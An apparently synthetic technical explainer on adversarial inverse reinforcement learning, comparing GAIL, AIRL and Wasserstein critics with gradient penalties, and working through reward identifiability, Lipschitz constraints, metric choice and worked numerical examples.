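# Wasserstein critics and gradient penalties in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

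## Learning a reward from demonstrations through an adversarial game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing that reward by hand is often the hard part. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples of tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to write a reward for.

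Since the mid-2010s, a popular family of methods has learned from demonstrations by training two neural networks against each other. One network chooses actions, and the other scores those actions against the expert's. The score serves as the reward. In one branch, the score measures a Wasserstein distance between the two sets of behaviour. This works only if the scoring network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes faster than its input. The usual way to enforce this limit is to add a gradient penalty to the training loss. Most of the difficulties in interpreting such a score already arise in the older branches, which use a classifier instead.

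### Policies, occupancy measures and entropy

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a rule P(s′|s,a) for the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

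The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted distribution over the state-action pairs that the policy visits:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The expected return equals the average of r under ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ, so a policy affects its return only through its occupancy measure. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) rely on an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits.

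People do not always take the best action, and a model that gives every inferior action probability zero would call most human demonstrations impossible. The usual remedy is to assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the action distribution, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), and τ is the entropy weight. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a closed form, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives for τ = 1. For general τ it reads

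Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ )

Q is the value of taking action a and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, V is the value of the state, and A = Q − V is the advantage. If there are two actions and their Q values differ by 1, the soft-optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1.

### The max-min problem

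Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward, within some class R, that makes the expert look good and every other policy look bad. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it in terms of rewards (Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped). With the entropy weight included, it is

max over r in R of { E_expert[r] + min over π of ( −E_π[r] − τH(π) ) }

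The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the policy that does best on the proposed reward. The outer problem adjusts the reward to favour the expert over that policy. The expert can at best match the inner policy, because its own policy is among the candidates in the inner problem. The expression in braces therefore cannot exceed −τH(π_expert), and it reaches that ceiling exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for r. If R contains any such rewards, they are all equally good solutions.

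Ho and Ermon showed that if r may be any function, the game produces a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and the learned costs are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Exact matching is not useful in practice, because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the policy would have to avoid every pair that was missed. Practical methods therefore restrict or penalise the reward, and each choice corresponds to a different way of measuring how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the expert's. Ho and Ermon's choice leads to a classifier, while restricting R to 1-Lipschitz functions leads to the Wasserstein-1 distance.

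### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The tie among solutions is large. The simplest case is a constant: adding the same number to every reward shifts all returns equally. (If episodes can end early this fails, since a positive constant then pays the agent to stay alive.)

Potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, where h can be any function of the state. Adding a constant is the special case where h is the same in every state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −h(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Kang restates a theorem that goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. With the dynamics, discount and entropy weight fixed, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states. Even perfect knowledge of the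 expert's policy leaves one free number per state, so more data cannot shrink this set of rewards.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the best action in each state unchanged, so without an entropy bonus, the reward's scale can't be inferred from demonstrations. With the bonus, as Gleave and Toyer point out, scaling changes the soft-optimal policy, making it less random when the factor exceeds 1. But the policy depends only on the ratio r/τ, where τ is the entropy weight. An expert with twice the reward and twice the entropy weight behaves identically, so demonstrations determine the reward's scale only if τ is known.

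Without an entropy bonus (τ = 0), every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so r = 0 explains any demonstration and always solves the max-min problem. With τ > 0 and the same number of actions in every state, the soft-optimal policy for r = 0 is uniformly random, so the zero reward fits only an expert who acts uniformly at random. The entropy term rules out this degenerate solution for any other expert, but it does not remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping.

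All of this assumes that the expert's policy is known everywhere. Gleave and Toyer add that many rewards match on the demonstrated states but imply different behaviour in states the demonstrations never reach.

### One round of the game

Solving the inner problem from scratch would take a full reinforcement-learning run for every candidate reward. Adversarial methods instead update both the reward and the policy in small steps. One round goes as follows.

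1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs that it visits.
2. Train the discriminator D(s,a), a network with an output between 0 and 1, to tell the expert's pairs (label 1) from the policy's pairs (label 0).
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each recorded pair, for example log D − log(1 − D), which is positive where the pair looks like the expert's.
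4. Improve the policy on that reward with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then return to the first step.

In each round, Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the discriminator and then one step with TRPO, a policy optimiser that limits how much the policy can change in a single update, so that a noisy reward does not destabilise it. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) still uses this cycle, adapted to a simulated vehicle speed controller, and describes unstable learning as a known weakness of the framework.

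The reward in the third step depends on the current policy. It marks where that policy differs from the expert, so it changes as the policy changes. This makes it the right signal for steering the policy, but a doubtful basis for inferring what the expert wants.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is Ho and Ermon's method, and its discriminator is an ordinary classifier. With the expert labelled 1 (Ho and Ermon label the policy 1, which changes only signs), it maximises

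E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

At each pair the best output balances the two occupancy measures:

D(s,a) = ρ_expert(s,a) / ( ρ_expert(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) )

Substituting this into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two measures. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal, so minimising it moves the policy towards the expert's.

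But when the two measures coincide, the formula gives D = 0.5 at every pair that the expert visits. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is then zero, and the other common choices, log D and −log(1 − D), are constant. At pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, the discriminator's output does not affect the objective, so the network may produce anything there. A new agent trained on this saved discriminator would therefore receive the degenerate reward described in the previous paragraphs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the discriminator cannot serve as a valid cost or reward. In practice, training stops before perfect convergence and D still varies somewhat, but that variation reflects the last policy's errors.

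GAIL still imitates well. Ho and Ermon found that it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on physics-based control tasks, and that it matched the expert on a simulated humanoid with every number of demonstrations they tried.

### AIRL's discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the form of the classifier so that a reward can survive convergence. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write

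D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) )

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability of the action, which the algorithm computes and fills in. The log-odds then simplify:

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so a policy that maximises this reward maximises f plus entropy, with an entropy weight of 1.

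At convergence D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now that means exp(f) = π_expert(a|s), or

f = log π_expert(a|s) = A(s,a)

which is the expert's advantage. Take an expert who goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. GAIL's converged discriminator assigns both actions the same score. AIRL's f is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, and the gap of 2.20 is the difference in Q between the two actions. (If the expert's entropy weight was some other τ, f equals A/τ, which is the scaling ambiguity again.) Before convergence f contains something extra. Solving the optimal-classifier formula for an unrestricted f gives log π_expert(a|s) plus log( ρ_expert(s)/ρ_π(s) ), a term for how much more often the expert visits the state than the policy does, and it vanishes only when the two agree.

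The advantage is a legitimate reward for the environment it came from, since an agent that maximises it will copy the expert. Kang's objection is that it holds no more information than the expert's action probabilities. An action may have a high advantage because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and f does not separate the two. If the environment changes, so does where actions lead, and f goes on rewarding the old route. To split the two parts, Fu and colleagues give f a fixed structure:

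f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the candidate reward, and h is a potential meant to absorb any shaping.

### When g is the expert's reward

If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, so each action leads to one next state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so setting g = r and h = V solves the game. The theorem gives conditions under which this is the only solution, apart from a constant.

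The proof is short. Write δ = g − r and Δ = h − V for the two errors. At the optimum, every possible transition satisfies

δ(s) − Δ(s) = −γΔ(s′)

The left side does not depend on the action, so Δ must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two such states are linked, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of links connect every pair of states. In that case, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

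Decomposability fails in some ordinary environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so no chain connects the two colours. An argument in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) can be used to construct an altered reward for this grid. With γ = 0.9, the altered reward adds 0.9 on every white cell and subtracts 1 on every black one. These changes cancel over each pair of moves, so behaviour stays the same and AIRL cannot detect the difference. But if the agent later gains a "stay" action, it can earn the extra 0.9 at every step by staying on white, and the altered reward leads to quite different behaviour from the true one. If the stay action had been available during the demonstrations, all cells would have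 been linked and the problem would not have arisen.

The other conditions matter as much. If g may depend on the action, every h has some g that makes the solution perfect, and the shaping ambiguity returns in full. If the dynamics are random, f varies with the next state but the advantage does not, so exact equality may be impossible, as Kang notes. Even if equality holds on average, recovery requires that no non-constant Δ has the same expected next value under every action. Fu and colleagues state one of their theorems for any decomposable dynamics, but the proof infers equal values at each successor state from equal expectations, which is valid only when the dynamics are deterministic. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that satisfy decomposability and still leave a non-constant potential, and instead proposes a condition on the rank of the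 transition matrix, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. This condition probably does not suffice in general, because two states that lead only to each other, with one action in each, satisfy it, yet an agent without choices reveals nothing about its reward.

### Copying behaviour and reusing a reward

Good imitation and recovery of the expert's reward do not always go together, as Fu and colleagues' experiments show. On standard control benchmarks, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when trained and tested in the same environment. On the simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1839.8 and GAIL 1642.8, compared with the expert's 1811.2, while GAIL scored higher on the four-legged "ant". One could not tell from these scores alone which method had learned a usable reward. Restricting AIRL's g to states, as the theorem requires, lowered its half-cheetah score to 891.9.

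The differences appeared when they changed the environment and trained a new policy on the saved reward. In one test, they moved the opening in a maze wall from one side to the other. In the other, they shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs, so the old gait no longer worked. Scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, g depends on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
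| AIRL, g depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, policy carried over unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. On the ant, an agent trained with it learned to crawl forwards, which no other learned reward achieved, but scored well under half of what an agent trained with the true reward did. This is evidence that the learned reward was useful, but not that it matched the true one, and the theory does not predict how much of the gap to expect. Fu and colleagues assert that all their environments are decomposable, while Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks like these are. The clearest evidence of recovery comes from small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where Fu and colleagues could compare the rewards directly. There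 the state-only version reproduced the true reward up to a constant. The state-action version had learned a shaped advantage, and did little better than random behaviour once the transitions changed.

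## How a Wasserstein critic becomes a reward function

GAIL and AIRL both train a classifier and then convert its output into a reward. A Wasserstein method measures how far the policy's behaviour would have to move to match the expert's. In theory, it needs no conversion because the critic, the function that measures this distance, already has the form of a reward.

### Transport plans and critics

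Think of the policy's occupancy measure as a pile of sand and the expert's as the shape the pile should take. A coupling is a plan for the move. Formally, it is a joint distribution Γ(x,y) over pairs of state-action points whose x-part follows the policy's occupancy measure and whose y-part follows the expert's, so Γ(x,y) is the mass that goes from x to y. Given a distance d(x,y) between points, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance under the cheapest plan:

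W₁(ρ_π, ρ_expert) = min over couplings Γ of E_Γ[ d(x,y) ]

Suppose the points are positions on a line. The policy spends half its time at 1 and half at 5, and the expert spends half at 0 and half at 4. Moving 1 to 0 and 5 to 4 covers an average distance of 1, while moving 1 to 4 and 5 to 0 covers an average of 4. The first plan has the smallest average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. Finding the best plan takes more computation as the number of samples grows. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) puts an exact solution at the order of N³ log N operations for N samples from each side.

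Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality replaces the search over plans with a search over functions:

W₁(ρ_π, ρ_expert) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of { E_expert[f] − E_policy[f] }

Half of this theorem has a short proof. Under any coupling, the gap on the right is the average of f(y) − f(x), and a 1-Lipschitz f cannot change by more than d(x,y) between x and y. So the gap of any 1-Lipschitz function is at most the cost of every transport plan. In the example, f(x) = −x averages −2 on the expert and −3 on the policy. Its gap of 1 equals the cost of the first plan, so the gap is the largest possible and the cost is the lowest possible.

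Proving that the two bounds always meet is the hard part. *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) states that, for Euclidean distance, a best plan and a best function both exist if the average distance from the origin is finite under both distributions. The critic is the network trained to find f.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020), in arguing for methods without a critic, points out that this form, with one function for both distributions, is special to the Wasserstein-1 distance. For other costs, such as squared distance, the dual generally needs two different functions, and Xiao and colleagues caution that the two may not correspond to any valid reward.

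### Why the critic counts as a reward

The entropy-regularised problem can put the policy's choice outermost, as Xiao and colleagues do:

min over π of { −τH(π) + max over r in R of ( E_expert[r] − E_π[r] ) }

If R is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions, the inner maximum is the dual formula with f renamed r. The problem becomes to minimise −τH(π) + W₁(ρ_π, ρ_expert), which is their Proposition 3.1, and the best critic is the reward that most favours the expert over the current policy. (With finitely many states and actions it makes no difference to the value whether the reward or the policy comes first, because the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure.)

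Dividing the gap by 1 − γ gives the amount by which the expert's return exceeds the policy's when r is the reward. A small Wasserstein distance therefore guarantees good imitation under every 1-Lipschitz reward. At γ = 0.99, for example, a distance of 0.01 means that the policy's return is at most 1 below the expert's under any of these rewards. Because the guarantee holds for all of them, it doesn't require knowing which one is the true reward, but it also doesn't help identify it.

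Proposition 3.2 fits the method into Ho and Ermon's framework, in which any cost function c is allowed but carries a penalty ψ(c). The penalty that produces the Wasserstein distance is

ψ(c) = max over occupancy measures ρ of { E_ρ[c] − E_expert[c] − W₁(ρ, ρ_expert) }

For a 1-Lipschitz cost this is zero, because duality keeps the cost gap from exceeding the distance and choosing ρ = ρ_expert gives zero. A steeper cost incurs a penalty only if some achievable policy would make the gap exceed the distance. Potential shaping cancels from the gap, so it leaves ψ unchanged however steep the shaping term is. A hard 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the slope itself, so when two rewards differ only by shaping, one may satisfy the constraint while the other violates it.

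Xiao and colleagues also describe GAIL as a transport problem in which the cost between all points is constant and the two dual functions are log D and log(1 − D), so no wrong action is nearer to the right one than any other. But the resemblance is loose, because under a constant cost every transport plan has the same total cost. The transport problem therefore contains no information about the policy, and all of GAIL's signal comes from the logarithms.

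### What the limit on slope does

The gap E_expert[f] − E_policy[f] is linear in f, so if some f has a gap of 0.1, then 1000f has a gap of 100. Gradient ascent on an unconstrained critic would therefore increase the scale of its outputs without limit. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) states as a theorem that the largest gap over all functions is 0 if the two distributions are equal and infinite otherwise.

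Some limit is therefore necessary, and each choice gives a different distance. Integral probability metrics are the distances that take the largest gap over some class of functions. Functions with values between −1 and 1 give the total variation distance (twice its value under the other common convention). Functions of limited overall size, built by adding bumps of a fixed shape called the kernel, give maximum mean discrepancy. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence, a类 of distance that compares probabilities point by point. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a φ-divergence, so no class of rewards makes the plain gap equal to GAIL's objective.

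If the limit on slope is k instead of 1, the maximum becomes k times the distance and the best critic becomes k times as large, because multiplying by k turns every 1-Lipschitz function into a k-Lipschitz one and dividing by k reverses this. The reward's scale therefore comes from the designer's choice of k and not from the demonstrations. This scale affects a soft-optimal policy, which depends on r/τ, so doubling k has the same effect as halving the entropy weight τ. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) calls the factor k irrelevant for training an image generator, and *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (Adler and Lunz, 2018) mentions an image generator that used k = 750.

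Adding a constant to f doesn't change the gap, so the limit leaves the reward's offset free. The offset still matters when episodes can end early. In *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried six ways of turning a Wasserstein critic's output into a reward on three simulated control tasks. Three transformations that are always positive worked on every task. The raw output, the reward that the theory prescribes, did well on the half-cheetah but no better than random actions on the other two tasks, although the paper's closing summary counts it as suitable for two of the three. The likely explanation is that positive rewards encourage the agent to keep the episode going.

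Such transformations have drawbacks. The sigmoid σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), one of the successful ones, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope never exceeds 1/4 and is nearly zero for large outputs, so critic values of 10 and 12 become rewards that differ by 0.00004. A policy trained on this reward no longer minimises the Wasserstein distance. The theory allows any constant to be added to the critic, but with the sigmoid, that constant determines which part of the reward is flat.

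### An expert at 0 and a policy at θ

Suppose the expert is always at 0 on a line and the policy is always at θ. A classifier can separate them perfectly for any nonzero θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. The mixture puts half its mass on each point, so both KL divergences are log 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore about 0.69 whether θ is 0.001 or 1000, and it drops to 0 only at θ = 0.

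The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, since the only transport plan moves all the mass between the policy's point at θ and the expert's point at 0. The critic f(x) = −|x| attains this distance because it equals 0 at the expert's point and −|θ| at the policy's. Every step towards the expert raises the reward by the length of the step. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a version of this example with two parallel line segments instead of two points.

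| Functions allowed | Distance | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz | Wasserstein-1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Values between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gaussian bumps of width 1, limited size | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| (classifier) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Maximum mean discrepancy follows the Wasserstein distance for small θ and then levels off, because the kernel barely distinguishes between distances much larger than its width.

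An image generator learns by differentiating through the critic, so it cannot learn from a flat discriminator. The argument needs some adjustment for imitation, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm does not differentiate the reward. It only receives the reward's values at the points the policy visits, and the critic's slope ranks those points. If the policy sometimes reaches 3 and sometimes 5, the critic gives −3 and −5, and the algorithm learns to prefer 3. A perfect classifier outputs 0 at both points, so the algorithm cannot learn which is better.

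Real classifiers are rarely perfect. Ho and Ermon update their classifier with a single gradient step per round, which probably leaves enough slope to learn from and would help explain why GAIL works as well as it does. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026), a paper on learning simulated physical skills from recorded motion, still cites the weak signal between distant distributions as a reason to prefer transport-based rewards, but it claims only that the signal "can" be weak.

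When θ is positive, f(x) = −x has the same gap as −|x|, so it is also a solution, but it keeps rising beyond the expert. Policy data on both sides of the expert rule out −x. Petzka and colleagues prove that −|x| is optimal when the expert's data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the policy's data are an even mixture of bell curves centred on −1 and 1. In that case, −x has a gap of zero.

### WAIL and its convergence theorem

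Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning (WAIL), the algorithm of Xiao and colleagues, alternates between a critic step and a TRPO policy step. It replaces the hard constraint with a charge on pairs of samples, where y comes from the expert and x from the policy:

( r(y) − r(x) − d(x,y) )² / 4ε, whenever r(y) − r(x) exceeds d(x,y)

This works for any distance d, and a smaller ε enforces the constraint more strictly. (Most later methods limit the critic's gradient instead. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds its reward's Lipschitz constant by way of the constants of the networks that make it up.)

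For any fixed ε the result is only an approximation, as Zhu and colleagues stress, and in the two-point example it is worst when the policy is close to the expert. With an unrestricted r, the best gap is |θ| + 2ε and the objective's value is |θ| + ε, so the error is small relative to |θ| when the policy is far away. But the average slope between the two points is 1 + 2ε/|θ|, which at ε = 0.05 is 1.01 for θ = 10, 2 for θ = 0.1 and 11 for θ = 0.01. The reward gets steeper as the policy approaches the expert, until the network's own smoothness limits the slope.

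Xiao and colleagues also give a convergence theorem. It states that the algorithm returns an optimal reward and its corresponding policy if the sum of √δ_k over all rounds is finite, where δ_k is the limit on how much the policy may change in round k, measured by KL divergence. I think the theorem relies too heavily on this condition. A finite sum caps the total distance the policy can travel, so the policy must converge, but the proof doesn't establish that it converges to the expert's behaviour. For example, limits that start tiny and shrink quickly also satisfy the condition, and they would leave the policy close to where it began.

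### Linear rewards over whole trajectories

A stronger guarantee holds for a much smaller class of rewards. *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) compares whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs, and replaces the 1-Lipschitz functions with weighted sums of known features. Its motivating example is scheduling work shifts, where the features might be the number of holiday requests granted and how evenly the work is spread. The algorithm solves the planning problem with the current weights w, then moves w a small step in the direction of the expert's average features minus the learner's.

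The loss is the amount by which the learner's plans outscore the expert's under the current weights w. Each best score is a maximum of functions linear in w, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is a global one. Kitaoka and Eto prove that if the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, the best weights found so far come within any desired error of the minimum loss after finitely many steps. The loss is not convex in the weights of a neural critic, so the proof does not apply there.

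The result has three limitations.

- Linear rewards can miss differences that a 1-Lipschitz critic detects. With position as the only feature, an expert at 0 and a policy that is half the time at −1 and half at 1 have the same average, so the linear gap is 0 while the Wasserstein distance is 1.
- The theorem covers the problem with the reward chosen outermost, and Kitaoka and Eto note that swapping the order may change the answer.
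- If w = 0 is allowed, it has zero loss, so the algorithm can converge to the zero reward.

*Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (Kitaoka, 2026) avoids the last problem in its main results by using non-negative weights that sum to 1. For planning problems with integer variables, it bounds the number of steps after which every observed plan is exactly optimal under the learned weights. With N observations and d features, the bound grows like N²d⁴ for some well-structured problems but can grow exponentially in d in general. Other weights may still explain the same plans equally well.

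### The distance between states is part of the reward

Whether a critic is 1-Lipschitz depends on the choice of distance d. WAIL's experiments use Euclidean distance between concatenated state and action vectors, so the units of each entry matter. If position is in metres, a 1-Lipschitz critic can rise by at most 1 per metre. Converting position to decimetres changes the limit to 1 per decimetre, so the reward can be ten times as steep in that direction, although the task is the same.

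Changing the unit has an even larger effect on the balance between coordinates. Suppose the policy is wrong by 1 metre in position and 1 radian in angle, and the expert's data and the policy's are again single points. Along the line between them, the best critic's gradient must point towards the expert and have length 1. With position in metres, the critic's slope is 0.71 per metre and 0.71 per radian. With position in decimetres, the error is (10, 1), and the slope is 9.95 per metre and 0.0995 per radian. A tenfold change of unit has changed the ratio a hundredfold, and the policy now gains little reward by correcting its angle.

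Adler and Lunz show that a function is 1-Lipschitz under a given norm exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 in the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If d instead adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. The slope in each coordinate is then limited to 1 separately, so a steep slope in position doesn't reduce the slope allowed in angle. With this distance, the same change of unit changes the ratio only tenfold.

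Zhu and colleagues advise normalising the inputs so that no coordinate dominates. The usual way is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is still a choice of metric. *FOCUS* (2026), which imitates from observed states alone, takes its statistics from the expert's data. With a scheme of this kind, if a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians in the expert's data, one radian becomes a hundred units and the reward can be a hundred times as steep in that joint. This is sensible if the expert was holding the joint still on purpose, but harmful if the joint doesn't matter. If the statistics keep updating during training, the metric also changes after the critic is partly trained.

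Discrete actions usually enter the network as one-hot vectors, with a 1 in the chosen action's place and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so in a given state a 1-Lipschitz reward can differ by at most 1.41 between any two actions. In a one-step problem with two actions and τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy for such a reward picks the better action at most about 80% of the time. Matching an expert who picks it 99% of the time requires rescaling the action vectors, raising k or lowering τ. Numbering the actions 0, 1, 2, 3 instead would let the reward differ by up to 3 between the first and last actions, but by only 1 between neighbours. This suits ordered actions such as gears, but not compass directions.

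### Learning the metric

Euclidean distance can mislead even with well-chosen units. Two points on either side of a maze wall are close together on the map, but the path between them is long. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the distance together with the reward, but if training can increase the gap by enlarging the distances, the gap has no maximum, as with an unconstrained critic. One remedy is to bound the distance. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that learns features adversarially but compares them by the angle between them, so no two points can be more than 2 apart.

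In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first learn the metric and then freeze it. They train a value function on 10,000 state pairs from random behaviour to predict which states an agent will pass through on the way to various goals. Part of this network maps each state s to a vector φ(s), and states with similar likely futures tend to get similar vectors. The critic takes φ(s) and φ(s′) as inputs, so an ordinary Euclidean limit on its slope applies in the latent space. The reward can change abruptly across a wall if φ puts the two sides far apart, but no critic can distinguish two states that φ maps to the same vector.

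On four simulated locomotion tasks, with a single expert trajectory and no expert actions, the average score was 99.07 with the embedding and 74.36 without it. The expert's own scores range from 88 to 117. Nearly all of the gain came from two tasks, the walker and the ant. The difference was larger in a medium-sized maze with slightly perturbed starting states, where the score was 143.42 with the embedding and −17.00 without it. These scores all measure the trained policy, so they don't show whether the latent reward is any closer to the expert's.

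The embedding doesn't help every Wasserstein method. When Yang and colleagues added it to Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the average score fell from 89.92 to 53.04, and the score on the ant task fell from 87.59 to 3.42.

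## Which reward the Lipschitz constraint selects

The Wasserstein game produces a policy and a critic, and inverse reinforcement learning needs something useful from the critic. The exact game, with unlimited data and no approximation by neural networks, shows how much of the expert's reward the critic can contain:

min over π, max over k-Lipschitz r of { E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − τH(π) }

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy averaged over the states it visits, which puts it on the same scale as the two average rewards.

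### The saddle point

A solution is a saddle point, a policy and a reward that are each optimal given the other. The policy is soft-optimal for the reward, and no other k-Lipschitz function gives a larger gap between the expert and that policy. Ho and Ermon describe inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward in such a pair and ordinary reinforcement learning as finding the policy.

The game constrains the policy much more than the reward. Ho and Ermon prove that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the two have on average. When τ > 0, two different occupancy measures can't both be optimal, because their mixture would have a better objective value. The objective is linear in r, so this argument doesn't apply to rewards. There may be many optimal rewards, and the same policy is soft-optimal for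 all of them.

### Two actions and one slope

In a one-step example, the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 0 otherwise. The critic is r(a) = g·a, so its slope g is also the difference in reward between the two actions. The actions are a distance of 1 apart, so the Lipschitz constraint is |g| ≤ k.

A soft-optimal policy chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)). If the expert's entropy weight is also τ, setting p = 0.9 gives the true gap, g = τ ln 9 ≈ 2.197τ.

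For a given policy, the critic maximises g(0.9 − p), so g = k whenever p is below 0.9. The policy therefore minimises k|0.9 − p| − τH(p). The minimum is at p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/τ)) if that value is below 0.9, and at p = 0.9 otherwise.

| τ | k | Gap needed to match the expert | Learned gap | Policy's probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.197 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.197 | 2 | 0.881 |
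| 1 | 3 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.9 |

### When a reward fits under the limit

With τ = 0.4 and k = 1, the required gap of 0.879 is below the limit and the policy matches the expert. More generally, if some k-Lipschitz reward makes the expert soft-optimal, the optimal policy is the expert's, and the optimal rewards are exactly the k-Lipschitz ones for which the expert is soft-optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for any convex class of rewards. The k-Lipschitz functions form a convex class because an average of two of them is never steeper than k.

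The constraint excludes candidate rewards that are too steep, but it does not select gentler rewards over steeper ones within the limit. This matters a great deal when there is more than one state, but not in the two-action example, where only one value of g fits.

Even a unique reward can have the wrong scale, because behaviour determines only the ratio r/τ. If the expert's entropy weight is 1, a learner with τ = 0.4 imitates the expert perfectly but recovers only 40% of the true reward gap of 2.197. Lowering τ therefore makes it easier to fit a sharp expert under the Lipschitz limit, but it also shrinks the learned reward.

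### When the constraint binds

With τ = k = 1, no permitted reward makes the expert optimal. The learned gap is 1 instead of 2.197, and the policy chooses action 1 only 73.1% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that when no reward in the class makes the expert optimal, the game finds the one for which the expert is least suboptimal.

Their later work gives this a statistical meaning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the expert's shortfall under a reward r equals the entropy weight times a KL divergence. The divergence compares the expert's trajectories with those of the soft-optimal policy for r:

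J*(r) − J(r, π_expert) = τ · KL( expert's trajectories ‖ soft-optimal trajectories for r )

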